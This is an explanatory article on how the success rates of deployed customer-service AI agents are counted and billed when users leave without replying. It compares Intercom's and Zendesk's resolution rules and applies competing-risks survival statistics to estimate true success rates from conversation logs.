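# Measuring whether deployed AI agents succeed when dissatisfied users leave without saying so

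## How an agent's success rate is counted, and where silent leavers fall

Here, an AI agent means a program built on a language model that deals with the public on an organisation's behalf. People write or speak to it in their own words, and it answers from the organisation's documents. Many agents can also do small jobs such as changing an address or issuing a refund. A deployed agent is one that people are already using for real problems. The best-documented ones work in customer service, where they take requests first and pass the ones they cannot handle to human staff.

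Companies and public bodies that run these agents usually report performance as a single figure, the percentage of requests that the agent "resolved", "contained" or "deflected". Software computes this percentage from a log of what users typed and when they stopped. People want to know the agent's true success, meaning whether it solved the user's problem, whatever the log shows. Many users stop typing without indicating whether it did, and the reported percentage depends heavily on how the software counts them.

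### How conversations end

A conversation with an agent can end in five ways. The user may confirm success, with something like "OK thanks". The agent may pass the conversation to a human (escalation). The user may complain that the answer failed and leave without asking for a human. In the other two endings, the user stops replying, either after the agent has given an answer or after it has asked a question, such as what the order number is.

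A silent leaver is a user who stops responding without confirming success, complaining or asking for a human. Silent leavers may be satisfied, since someone who wanted a shop's opening hours and got them has no reason to write back. But a user who has received the same useless help article three times may also leave without replying, and the two look alike in the log.

Silence after an answer is worth counting separately from silence after a question, because an agent that is still asking questions has often not yet given the user anything that could solve the problem. Microsoft makes roughly this distinction in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, a session with a newer, generative agent counts as "resolved implied" if it times out when nothing is waiting for the user's input, and as "abandoned" if it times out after 30 minutes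 without reaching a resolved or escalated state. With what Microsoft calls classic agents, a session still counts as resolved if the user lets it lapse without confirming anything, as long as the agent has reached its closing step. The detailed panel shows implied and confirmed resolutions separately, but both go into the same "resolved" total.

### Three rates and one example

Take 1,000 conversations with one agent. In 200 of them the user ends up with a human. In 300 the user confirms that the agent solved the problem. The other 500 end in silence. (Nobody in this invented example complains and then leaves, which keeps the arithmetic short.)

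The containment rate, here 80%, is the share of conversations that end without going to a human, whether or not the agent solved anything. In *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems*, Higgins, Widdows and colleagues (2021) called it one of the most common measures in the industry and tied it directly to the money businesses save by automating. They worked at LivePerson, which sells chat software, so they were in a position to know. They also explained that academic papers seldom report it because most research systems have no human staff to take over a conversation. Containment is a tolerable measure of labour saved, but it is misleading when read as a count of people helped.

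"Deflection rate" measures much the same thing, and its written definitions can be very broad. Intercom sells customer-service software, including an agent called Fin. Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes*, a glossary for client businesses, lists three groups under deflected conversations: those that Fin resolved, those where the customer left before receiving an answer, and those where the customer left after reacting negatively to the last answer. So a person who types "that didn't help" and gives up counts toward Fin's deflection rate, but not its resolution rate.

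The resolution rate is the share of conversations that the agent solved according to the operator's own rule, so it depends heavily on that rule. In the example, the rate is 30% if the rule accepts only confirmations and 80% if it also accepts silence. Intercom, which sells the Fin agent, estimates in its buyers' guide *AI Resolution Rate* that differing definitions change the rate by 20 to 30 percentage points, but it offers no data for the figure.

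The denominator of a success rate can change too. In the summer of 2026, Intercom stopped counting conversations in Fin's resolution rate if the agent was active but had no opportunity to answer. In Intercom's example, Fin is active in 750 of 1,000 conversations, able to answer in 500 and credited with resolving 250. The new formula raises the resolution rate from 33% (250 out of 750) to 50% (250 out of 500), although no more customers have been helped. Intercom published this arithmetic, left billing unchanged, and kept a separate "automation rate" (250 out of all 1,000) that the new formula doesn't affect. The change is also defensible, since it seems unfair to mark an agent down for topics that its owner told it to hand over. But the excluded conversations include those in which the customer asks for a human before asking the agent anything, and some of those customers may do so because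 of an earlier experience with the agent.

In Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (March 2026), technology chief Darragh Curran gave Fin's average resolution rate across clients as 67%. The undated buyers' guide gives 76%. Intercom reports gains of about one percentage point a month, which may explain the whole difference, but it does not state which denominator it used for the 76%, so the two figures may not be comparable.

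### Intercom's rule

According to its help page, Intercom counts a resolution when, after Fin's last answer, the customer either confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves without requesting further help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution" and charges the client business $0.99 for it, the same as for a confirmed one. Fin must have given an actual answer, so a reply to "hello" does not qualify. If Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer never responded, Intercom treats the conversation as abandoned and charges nothing.

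Applied to the 1,000 conversations, the rule gives a resolution rate of 80% and a bill of $792 if every silence followed an answer. If 100 of the 500 silences followed a clarifying question, the rate drops to 70% and the bill to $693. (Both figures assume that Fin had a chance to answer in all 1,000, and that the 200 handovers were of the unbilled kind.)

According to Intercom's help page, a customer who is frustrated with Fin's answer and just leaves counts as an assumed resolution, and the client pays. If Fin detects the frustration and escalates, the client does not pay, and Intercom advises clients to write escalation rules that make this more likely. The advice is sensible but limited, because a customer who leaves silently has typed nothing further from which Fin could detect frustration.

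Clients can switch on a setting called "collect information". If a customer then asks for more help or for a person, but goes quiet without supplying the extra details, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. The log therefore records a success even though the customer said the agent was not enough. This seems to contradict an assurance higher up the same page that a client never pays when a customer explicitly asks for a human. It also seems inconsistent with the rule for clarifying questions, under which the client pays nothing if the customer goes silent.

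Intercom deducts a resolution it has already counted if the customer later returns to the same conversation and asks for more help, even in a later billing period. If the customer instead phones or sends a new email, that starts a new conversation, and the original resolution still counts. evidueMaker (2026), a user of Intercom's forum, pointed out this gap in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* and asked whether anyone had measured it, but no reply gave a rate.

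Two client businesses have posted counts on that forum, with conflicting results. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025) reviews four weeks of tickets. Fin took part in 40 and marked 16 (40%) as resolved. bosbeest judged that 9 of those 16 were not solved, which leaves 7 of 40, or 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, apparently a slip). This is weak evidence, because it rests on an annoyed customer's reading of 16 tickets. A participant in evidueMaker's thread audited Fin's resolutions at a business with about 2,000 conversations a month, and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. That base is far larger, but the auditor was answering a somewhat different question. In most of the bad cases, the auditor judged Fin's answer good and blamed the customer for not following or not liking it, even though the customer's problem remained. An audit of this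 kind also finds only people who show in writing that they are struggling or who come back, so it misses struggling customers who do neither.

Intercom itself has misstated the rule. At an event in May 2025, it told clients that a staff member's reply after Fin's answer would cancel the resolution and the charge. Intercom's staff later corrected this in bosbeest's thread, saying that the charge stands unless the customer asks for more help.

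### Zendesk's rule, and what changed in May 2026

Under a rule that Zendesk, a rival seller, introduced on 18 May 2026, a conversation must first go 72 hours without any follow-up from the customer. Zendesk then uses a language model to judge from the text whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. It counts conversations that pass as "verified resolutions" and those that fail as "contained resolutions". The client does not pay for contained resolutions or for "assisted escalations", which are conversations that reach a human.

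This is a stricter test than silence alone. A check of the text can catch an agent that answered the wrong question, or one that admitted it could not help. It cannot catch advice that reads well and then fails when the customer tries it, because the failure happens after the text has ended. (Language-model judges also make mistakes about what is in the text, which is a separate problem.)

Under the pricing that Zendesk introduced in August 2024, a chat already needed 72 hours of inactivity and an AI evaluation to count as an automated resolution, but the evaluation then checked whether the bot's response was "relevant", a lower bar than whether it resolved anything. An older version of Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* gives a shorter wait for the company's advanced messaging agents, which were evaluated by default two hours after the customer's first message. A customer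 who planned to try the suggested fix that evening would have had little chance to object before the evaluation.

Zendesk changed its headline rate in May 2026, and its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) gives the formula before and after. The denominator is still the sum of unassisted conversations (such as small talk), assisted escalations, contained resolutions and verified resolutions. The numerator used to be verified resolutions alone, but is now contained plus verified resolutions. The "automated resolution rate" therefore now counts as resolved conversations that Zendesk's own model did not certify as resolved.

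Suppose, in the running example, that the model passes all 300 confirmed conversations and 250 of the 500 silent ones. The old formula gives 55% and the new one gives 80%, which is the same as the containment rate. The agent has not changed, and the bill still covers 550 verified resolutions. The verified figure is also still available. Zendesk warned clients that their rate might go up, explaining that the new figure shows how much work the agents handle. It also applied the new definitions to past conversations, up to two years back. That makes the series consistent, but it also means that a manager looking at the chart should see no jump in May, and that a rate quoted from an old report will no longer match the dashboard.

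Even if Zendesk and Fin had identical rules about silence, their rates would not be comparable. The statuses that Zendesk (2026) announced in April label a conversation that triggers only small talk "unassisted" and keep it in the denominator. Since the summer, Fin's denominator has excluded people who type "hi" and then leave.

### Payment per resolution

These definitions would matter less if they only fed a dashboard. They also set the invoice. In TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem*, the analyst Craig Durr puts the going rates at $0.99 for Intercom, $0.50 for HubSpot (down from $1.00), and $1.50 or $2.00 for Zendesk depending on whether the client commits in advance. Durr argues that the prices are not comparable, because no standard exists for what "solved" means. (Durr also describes Zendesk as counting 72 hours of silence as a resolution, which leaves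 out the model's check.)

Sellers have a strong argument for charging per resolution. Business software used to carry a licence fee for each member of staff, which the client paid whether or not the software was useful. With a fee per conversation, the client still pays for failures. If the client pays only when the agent resolves a problem, as Curran argued for Intercom, the seller's revenue depends on the agent's performance, and the client can compare the cost of a resolution with the cost of a human doing the same work. Fin's buyers' guide puts that human cost at $6 to $12 a conversation, and adds that sellers who charge per conversation have less reason to define a resolution strictly. Zendesk (2026) goes further and promises that a dedicated evaluation model independently confirms every resolution the company charges for. The word "independently" warrants some doubt, because Zendesk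 runs the evaluation itself.

All of this works to the extent that the billed event is a solved problem, and it works less well where silence after an answer is enough to trigger the charge. Under Intercom's rule, the seller earns $0.99 from a customer who leaves silently, satisfied or not, and nothing from one who loses patience and demands a human. The client also does better in the short run when a frustrated customer gives up, because it pays $0.99 instead of $6 to $12 for staff time. The customer is the only one with an immediate reason to report the failure, and has already left. TechTarget notes that the seller both chooses the proxy for "solved" and sends the invoice.

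It is less clear how much this incentive affects what sellers do, and nothing in the published rules shows a seller tuning its agent to make dissatisfied customers leave quietly. Sellers also have reasons not to, since clients can read the conversations they paid for, and a business whose customers keep leaving unhelped will eventually notice. Since March 2026, Intercom has also charged the same $0.99 when Fin hands a conversation to a human at a point the client configured, though it still loses the fee when the handover happens because the customer asked for one.

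Intercom markets Fin with a stricter definition of success than its counting rules apply. Its guide to Fin tells buyers that Fin counts only "genuine, positive resolutions" and that they pay only when the problem is actually solved. The guide also advises them to ask any seller whether it counts conversations in which the customer stops responding. According to Intercom's own help page, Fin does count these conversations if it gave an answer first.

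### The range for true success

So how well did the agent in the example do? Suppose that everyone who confirmed success was right about it, and give the agent no credit for the 200 conversations that went to a human. Write *s* for the share of the 500 silent leavers whose problem the agent did solve. Then

true success = 0.30 + 0.50 × *s*

and the log contains nothing that fixes *s*. If none of the silent leavers got what they needed, true success is 30%. If all of them did, it is 80%. Every figure in between fits the same log equally well. The containment rate is what comes out of assuming that *s* is 1, and the confirmed rate is what comes out of assuming that it is 0. Neither assumption is at all plausible.

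The two assumptions are also open to question. People say "thanks" out of politeness, or before they have tried the advice. If one confirmation in ten is wrong, the bottom of the range falls to 27%. An agent that identifies the customer and finds the order before handing over has done something useful, though it has not solved the problem by itself.

A range of 50 points is too wide even to tell a better agent from a worse one. For example, we can compare the agent discussed so far (A) with an agent B that has a containment rate of 70% and a confirmed rate of 45%.

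| Of 1,000 conversations | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed to a human | 200 | 300 |
| Confirmed solved | 300 | 450 |
| Ended in silence | 500 | 250 |
| Containment rate | 80% | 70% |
| Confirmed rate | 30% | 45% |
| Confirmed rate, silent leavers left out | 60% | 60% |
| Range for true success | 30% to 80% | 45% to 70% |

A leads by ten points on containment, and B leads by fifteen on the confirmed rate. Excluding silent leavers gives a tie at 60% (300 out of 500 for A and 450 out of 750 for B). B's range of possible success rates lies entirely within A's, so we cannot rank the two agents from the logs. Even the generous assumption that silent leavers fare equally well with both agents leaves the ranking undecided, because A is better if more than 60% of them got what they needed and B is better if fewer did. There is also no particular reason to assume this, since many users may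 leave silently either because an agent answered quickly and correctly or because it frustrated them until they gave up.

Leaving out the silent leavers makes the estimated success rate unreliable because leaving is related to the outcome, so the people who leave differ from those who stay. Statisticians call this informative dropout. If users fell silent purely by accident, for example because they lost their connection, those who stayed would be a fair sample of everyone, and 60% would be a good estimate for both agents. But real users mostly leave because of what has just happened to them. Some have what they came for and see no point in saying so, which would make 60% too low. Others have given up, which would make it too high. Both groups are surely present, and without knowing their sizes, one cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

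Collecting more conversations does not narrow the range between 30% and 80%, because its width equals the share of silent leavers, and that share does not fall as the log grows. With 1,000 conversations, sampling error adds about three points of uncertainty on either side of each figure. With a million, that shrinks to about a tenth of a point, but the two figures are still 50 points apart because half of the conversations still ended in silence. Narrowing the range requires information about the silent leavers themselves. If some method could establish that between 50% and 70% of them got what they needed, agent A's true success rate would lie between 55% and 65%. A few hundred well-chosen cases might be enough to establish this.

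## Theory: treating success and giving up as competing events

In medical studies, as in agent deployments, some people leave before the outcome appears. A trial of a heart drug loses some patients because they move away, some because they die of cancer first, and others because the trial ends while they are still well. Statisticians have developed methods for such data, called survival analysis or time-to-event analysis. These methods also apply to conversations if we replace "the patient dies" with "the agent solves the problem". They let us count successes correctly when many users give up. However, a proof published in 1975 shows that one natural question about those users cannot be answered from the log, however long it is.

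### Censoring and the inactivity timeout

An event is censored when observation stops before anyone sees it, so only a limit on its timing is known. Suppose that at 2:10 pm an agent answers a question about a faulty router. The user writes nothing more, and the software closes the session at 2:40 under a 30-minute inactivity timeout. If the user tries the advice that evening and it works, this is right censoring, the most common kind, because the success came at some unknown time after the record ended.

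Left censoring, by contrast, means that the event happened before the first check. If the software checks only at 2:40 and finds the user gone, the user could have left at any time before then. If the user's last message was at 2:10, the departure must fall between 2:10 and 2:40, so it is interval-censored. An analyst who records the departure at 2:40 overstates how long the user waited before leaving by up to half an hour. *Regression analysis of interval-censored competing risks data with missing causes of failure* likewise classifies an event before the first monitoring time as left-censored and an event between two later monitoring times as interval-censored.

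Administrative censoring happens because the study stops. If an operator exports its log at midnight on 30 June, some conversations are still open, and their endings are missing for a reason that has nothing to do with the users in them. *Estimating a population cumulative incidence under calendar time trends* keeps this separate from loss to follow-up, where the person drops out before the closing date. Administrative censoring is usually harmless. (It can cause bias if the agent improves from month to month, because the newest conversations are then both the likeliest to succeed and the likeliest to be incomplete.)

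The user's behaviour determines when an inactivity timeout ends the record, because the timer runs out only if the user stops replying. The timeout is therefore not purely administrative, even though a fixed software rule triggers it. This matters because the standard methods rely on independent censoring, which Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, explain as the assumption that people who remain under observation have the same future risk of the event as people who no longer are. Informative dropout breaks this assumption. For a timeout, the assumption would mean that users who go quiet were exactly as likely to get a solution, had they carried on, as users who are still typing.

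### One hundred chats in three periods

Giving up is more than a gap in the record. It is a competing event, meaning an event that prevents the event of interest from happening in that conversation. (Escalation is another, since the agent cannot solve a problem it has passed on, but the example below leaves it out.)

As an example, we can follow 100 chats through three five-minute periods, counted from the start of each chat. For now, we assume that every ending is correctly labeled to show whether the user got a solution or gave up.

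| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats open at the start | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Agent solves the problem | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| User gives up | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Hazard of success | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Hazard of giving up | 30% | 40% | 50% |

The last two rows are cause-specific hazards. A cause-specific hazard is the chance that one particular event happens in a period, among the chats still open when the period starts. Write *n*ₖ for the number of chats open at the start of period *k*, *d*ₖ for the number solved in it and *g*ₖ for the number of users who give up. Then

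hazard of success = *d*ₖ / *n*ₖ

hazard of giving up = *g*ₖ / *n*ₖ

In continuous time, the hazard becomes a rate, which is the chance of the event in a very short interval, given that the chat is still open, divided by the length of the interval.

To get from hazards to a success rate, we also need the share of chats still open at each point. Call it *S*ₖ at the end of period *k*, with *S*₀ = 1:

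*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ × (1 − (*d*ₖ + *g*ₖ) / *n*ₖ)

This gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The cumulative incidence of success, meaning the share of all starters who have had a success by the end of period *k*, then builds up as

*F*ₖ = *F*ₖ₋₁ + *S*ₖ₋₁ × *d*ₖ / *n*ₖ

with *F*₀ = 0. Period 1 contributes 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. Period 2 contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, because only half of the chats were still open. Period 3 contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The total is 40%. The same steps for giving up yield 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 60%.

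This is the Aalen–Johansen estimate. Here it gives the same result as counting 40 solved chats out of 100. It becomes useful when the export date cuts some chats short, because it calculates each hazard from the chats still under observation.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is older and better known, and it is where the trouble starts. It was designed for a single kind of event, and it multiplies together the chances of getting through each period without that event. If the analyst treats giving up as censoring, the formula is

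1 − (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × (1 − *d*₃/*n*₃)

or 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 − 0.32 = 68%. The agent solved 40 problems out of 100, and a standard piece of software will report 68%.

The same calculation for giving up, with success treated as censoring, gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 79%. Added to the 68% estimated to succeed, that makes an impossible 147% of users. Austin and colleagues point out that separate Kaplan–Meier estimates always add up to too much in this way, while cumulative incidences add up correctly (here 40% and 60%). In their data on Canadian patients admitted to hospital with heart failure, the estimated five-year risk of cardiovascular death is 43.0% with Kaplan–Meier and 36.8% with cumulative incidence. The gap is wider in the chat example because giving up is so common there.

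### The question behind the 68%

The extra 28 successes arise because Kaplan–Meier lets the users who stay stand in for those who left. After period 1, 80 users have no solution, but only 50 of them are still in a chat, so each of the 50 counts as 1.6 users. The 10 successes in period 2 therefore count as 16, which leaves a weighted total of 64 users without a solution. Only 20 users are actually still present, so each now counts as 3.2, and the 10 successes in period 3 count as 32. Adding the 20 successes from period 1 gives 20 + 16 + 32 = 68.

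So 68% is an estimate of the share of users the agent would have helped by the end of period 3 if nobody had been able to give up. The estimate is correct if the users who gave up would have had the same chance of success in each later period as the users who stayed. That seems unlikely when users leave because the agent keeps sending them the wrong help article.

*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) calls a hypothetical figure like the 68% the risk "under elimination" of competing events, and a cumulative incidence like the 40% the risk "without elimination". Under the paper's definition, whether giving up counts as censoring depends on which risk the analyst wants. It counts for the 68%, because nobody knows what would have happened if the user had stayed, but not for the 40%, because we know the agent did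 not solve the problem in that chat.

The hypothetical question can be useful, for example to a product team that wants to know how many successes it loses to impatience. But Young and colleagues warn that such a question needs a well-defined intervention, and "if nobody had been able to give up" does not describe one. An operator could keep people in the chat with faster replies, a progress bar or a voucher, and these need not all produce the same success rate. Faster replies would also change how soon the agent solves the user's problem.

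Because the periods are coarse, the Kaplan–Meier estimate also depends on when users are assumed to leave within each one. The calculation above keeps users in the denominator for the period in which they give up, as though they all left at the end of it. If they all left at the beginning, the denominators would be 70, 30 and 10, and the estimate would be 100%. The cumulative incidence is 40% either way. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* gives a smaller example, in which three of five patients with hip replacements need a second operation and two die without one. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the risk of a second operation is 100%, although only 60% of the patients had one.

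An analyst can still code giving up as censored when the aim is only to calculate the hazard of success, as Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025) prove in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*. That hazard concerns only chats that are still open, which exclude those where the user has given up, however the departure is coded. The analyst makes an error if they then turn the success hazards into a probability and leave out the hazards of giving up.

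### Weighting the users who stay

If users who stay are a poor stand-in for users who leave, inverse-probability-of-censoring weights can help by matching the two groups more carefully. For each user still present, the analyst estimates the probability that someone with the same recorded history would have stayed that long, then weights the user by one divided by that probability. A user with a one-in-four chance of still being present counts as four users. The factors of 1.6 and 3.2 above are weights of this kind, calculated as if all users were alike.

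Now suppose half of the 100 chats are about simple requests and half are about hard ones. The totals in each period stay the same.

| | Simple requests | Hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1: open, solved, gave up | 50, 15, 5 | 50, 5, 25 |
| Period 2: open, solved, gave up | 30, 9, 6 | 20, 1, 14 |
| Period 3: open, solved, gave up | 15, 9, 6 | 5, 1, 4 |
| Estimated success if nobody gave up | 80.4% | 31.6% |

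With separate weights for the two groups, the overall estimate is 56%, the average of 80.4% and 31.6%. The earlier estimate of 68% was too high because it was calculated as if people with simple requests could represent people with hard ones.

The 56% estimate is right only if request type is the only thing that affects both leaving and success. Young and colleagues call the general assumption exchangeability, meaning that among users with the same measured history, leaving is unrelated to what would have happened later. A chat log records much of the relevant history, including the request, the waiting times and every attempt to rephrase. It doesn't record the user's deadline or temper, or whether a colleague has just given them the answer. A further assumption, positivity, is that some users of every kind stay. The hard requests come close to violating it. Only five remain in period 3,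 and the single success among them counts as 8.55 successes, so a different outcome in one of those chats would change the estimate for hard requests by 17 points.

Even perfect weights would only improve the estimate of what the success rate would be if nobody gave up. The actual success rate would still be 40%. Weights are better suited to records that end early for technical reasons, such as a server fault, where the actual outcome is missing.

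### Tsiatis's limit

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that data on the first event alone cannot show whether leaving is related to success, so an analyst cannot use them to check the assumption.

Each chat can be treated as having two times, one when the agent would solve the problem if the user waited indefinitely and one when the user would give up if no solution came. The log contains only the earlier time and which of the two it was. Tsiatis showed that for any set of such records, some model with independent times reproduces the records exactly, as do infinitely many models in which the times are related. A model that assumes independence will therefore always fit, and Tsiatis warned researchers against taking a good fit as any confirmation of that assumption.

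The table of 100 chats would look the same whether the agent could never have solved the problems of the 60 users who gave up or was about to solve all of them. Success without giving up would be 40% in the first case and 100% in the second. Bedford and Meilijson's *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* credits Peterson with the tightest limits that the data allow on this rate at any single point in time. In this example, the limits are 20% to 50% after period 1, 30% to 80% after period 2, and 40% to 100% after period 3.

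Tsiatis also gave a numerical example, with animals exposed to two causes of death whose times are related. If the first cause were the only one, 61% of the animals would survive to age 5 (in arbitrary units). Even with perfect data, an analyst who assumed the times were independent would calculate 47% when the relation is weak and 17% when it is stronger, and could not detect the mistake from the data.

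In practice, people have to use what they know about the events to judge whether they are independent. The statistics-training firm Statistical Horizons gives two examples in *For causal analysis of competing risks*. A spouse's death probably reveals little about whether the couple would have divorced, but a death from heart disease may well reveal something about that person's risk of cancer, because the two diseases share causes. Success and giving up in a chat look much more like the second example, since a confusing answer makes success less likely and departure more likely.

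*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) establishes conditions under which data on people's characteristics get around the theorem for two common families of model. The analyst must still assume that the model has the right form, so this mostly replaces one untestable assumption with another.

The theorem does not affect the cumulative incidence. Calculating the 40% required no assumption about how the two times are related, which is a strong reason to report it.

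### Comparing agents with two kinds of regression

Suppose the operator redesigns its chat window to make waiting less annoying but doesn't change the agent. Of the next 100 users, 10 give up in period 1, 14 in period 2 and 21 in period 3.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in periods 1, 2 and 3 | 20, 10, 10 | 20, 14, 21 |
| Gave up in periods 1, 2 and 3 | 30, 20, 10 | 10, 14, 21 |
| Hazard of success | 20%, 20%, 50% | 20%, 20%, 50% |
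| Cumulative incidence of success | 40% | 55% |
| Kaplan–Meier, giving up as censoring | 68% | 68% |

Fifteen more people in every hundred get a solution, and the Kaplan–Meier figure does not move at all.

Analysts usually make such comparisons with regression so they can adjust for differences such as the type of request. A cause-specific regression, typically a Cox model, estimates the hazard ratio, which is the factor by which a feature multiplies the hazard of success among users still in the chat. Here the ratio is 1, which correctly indicates that the redesign did not make the agent better at solving problems. A separate cause-specific regression for giving up would show that the redesign lowered the hazard of giving up.

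Fine–Gray regression instead models the subdistribution hazard, which keeps people in the denominator after they have given up. Before the redesign, this hazard of success is 20/100, then 10/80, then 10/70. (The 80 in period 2 are the 50 users still in a chat plus the 30 who gave up in period 1.) After the redesign it is 20/100, 14/80 and 21/66. Counting people who have left as still "at risk" of a solution ties the hazard directly to the cumulative incidence, even though they can no longer get one. Before the redesign, the chances of getting through each period without a solution multiply to 0.8 × 0.875 × 0.857 = 0.6, and one minus that is the cumulative incidence, 40%. Fine–Gray regression therefore shows whether a feature changes the share of all starters who end up with a solution.

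Cause-specific and Fine–Gray models can give very different results on real data. Among Austin and colleagues' heart patients, cancer had almost no association with cardiac death in the cause-specific model, with a hazard ratio of 0.96. In the Fine–Gray model the ratio was 0.82, probably because many cancer patients died of something else first, not because cancer protects the heart. Austin and colleagues suggest cause-specific models for studying causes and Fine–Gray models for predicting how many people will have the event. An engineer who wants to know whether a new model answers better therefore needs the cause-specific regression, while a manager forecasting how many customers will get a solution needs Fine–Gray.

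Plotting both events also helps. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) examined 1,406 leukaemia patients after bone marrow transplants. In a conventional analysis, patients over 30 seemed slightly more likely to be cured of relapse. But they also died in remission at about twice the rate of younger patients, so fewer of them lived long enough to relapse. Putter and Andersen recommend showing the cumulative incidence of relapse and of death side by side. For an agent, this would mean plotting one curve for success and another for giving up.

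Statisticians disagree about whether differences in hazards can show cause and effect, even in a randomized experiment. Young and colleagues argue that in general they cannot, because the people still present late in the study are no longer comparable between the groups. In the redesign example, the 42 users still present in period 3 include impatient people who would already have left under the old design. Beyersmann and colleagues reply that a difference between two whole hazard functions, measured from the start, does have a causal interpretation. They still advise analysts to routinely translate hazards into probabilities, so the dispute has little practical effect for someone comparing agents.

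All of these regressions need an event that really occurred. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied which habits went with longer use by fitting a Cox model to the ChatGPT histories that 36 American undergraduates donated. The event was abandoning ChatGPT altogether, rather than leaving one conversation. The model treats all 36 students as having quit at their last donated message, with no censoring. But every history ends at the donation date, even if the student kept using ChatGPT. A student who used it on the morning of the donation and again that evening counts as having quit. The usual treatment would censor such a student at the donation date.

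Ammari and colleagues acknowledge this and advise readers to treat the hazard ratios as descriptions of the donated records, not as forecasts. But they still conclude that breakdowns "did not drive students away", partly because inconsistent answers from ChatGPT had a hazard ratio of 0.01, which taken literally is a hundredfold reduction in the rate of quitting. The model has 23 explanatory variables for 36 students, which makes extreme estimates likely. Students with longer histories have also had more time to run into errors, so if the counts cover the whole history, longer use would itself produce part of the association. In a separate regression, students who got more inconsistent answers in one week used ChatGPT less in the next. Ammari and colleagues reconcile the two results with a theory about violated expectations, but unreliable hazard ratios would explain the conflict more simply.

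Test environments avoid the problem because the experimenter decides what counts as an ending. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran 84,540 trials in which a language model could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. The software records the step at which the model takes the small reward and right-censors any run that reaches step 20, so no run ends for an unrecorded reason. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the setting is not a proxy for full deployment.

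### When the log does not show which event occurred

The 40% figure depended on a correct label for every ending, but users who leave silently have no label. Statisticians call this kind of missing label a masked cause. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), a review of the statistical literature, distinguishes it from the problem Tsiatis described. Tsiatis's theorem concerns what would have happened to people who gave up, whereas a masked cause means we don't know who gave up.

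Masking makes even the cumulative incidence uncertain. At any moment, the chance of an unlabelled exit is the chance of an unlabelled success plus the chance of an unlabelled abandonment, and we can estimate only the sum from the log. Exit times give some information about the split, and an algorithm for estimating users' patience uses them, but this requires added assumptions about how people wait.

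Suppose half of the 40 users whose problems the agent solved type "thanks", and one in ten of the 60 who gave up types a complaint. The log then contains 20 confirmed successes, 6 complaints and 74 silent exits. Based on the log alone, the success rate could be anything from 20% to 94%.

The simplest way to fill in the missing labels is to assume that masking is unrelated to the true cause. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* traces this "masking-symmetry" assumption to Basu and Tiwari, who also required masking to be unrelated to the time of the event. For the 100 chats, silent exits would then have the same mix of outcomes as labelled ones. Since 20 of the 26 labelled exits are successes, the estimated success rate would be 77%, nearly double the true 40%. The assumption fails here because people who got help and people who did not are not equally likely to write back.

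Clinical trials can often avoid masking because staff record why a patient left, whereas a chat log doesn't record why a user left. Doms, Legrand and Lambert (2025), in *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal HRQoL Data*, used patients' recorded reasons for leaving in a study of cancer patients' quality of life. They modelled dropout related to death or worsening disease as one competing event and unrelated dropout as another, and treated the end of the study separately as administrative censoring.

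*Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data* (Bakoyannis, Zhang and Yiannoutsos, 2020) describes a closer parallel in East African HIV clinics. Many deaths go unreported, so when a patient stops coming, the clinic's records don't show whether the patient died or abandoned treatment. Outreach workers go into the community to find out, but they trace only a small subset of these patients because the work is difficult and expensive.

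Bakoyannis and colleagues use the traced patients to estimate what happened to the untraced ones. They fit a model on the traced patients only, which predicts how likely a missing patient is to have died, given the patient's characteristics and the time of disappearance. They then count each untraced patient as partly a death and partly a disengagement, in proportion to that probability, and estimate the hazards and cumulative incidences from these fractional counts. For chats, the traced subset would be a follow-up sample of users who left silently. If the operator learned what happened to a random 37 of the 74, and the agent had solved the problem for 10 of them, each of the other 37 would count as 10/37 of a success. The estimate would be 20% + 10% + 10% = 40%, which is correct.

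The method assumes that labels are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those the researchers traced have the same mix of outcomes as those they did not. This assumption is weaker than masking symmetry because it allows the mix to differ between, for example, simple and hard requests. Random selection makes the assumption true if everyone selected can be found and answers accurately. The assumption can fail if people who got help are easier to reach or more willing to reply. *Robustness intervals for competing risks analysis* (2025), which also deals with patients who may have died or may only have a gap in their care, addresses that possibility by replacing the single estimate with an interval.

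## Conversation logs: separating served users from silent leavers

Researchers have used conversation logs to estimate how many silent users had been served and how many had given up. Logs do not record why a user left, so the researchers relied on clues such as what both sides wrote, when they wrote it and how long the user had to wait. The most detailed studies come from a group around Antonio Castellanos and Galit Yom-Tov and use only data from chats with human staff. Their figures are not failure rates of AI agents, but an operator could try the same methods on an agent's log.

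### Customers who leave a queue silently

*Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) studies customers who wait in a chat queue for an employee. Some close the chat when they lose patience, and the software records that they left. Others switch to another tab or put down their phone without closing the chat, so the software keeps their place in the queue and eventually assigns them to an employee, who greets them after they have left.

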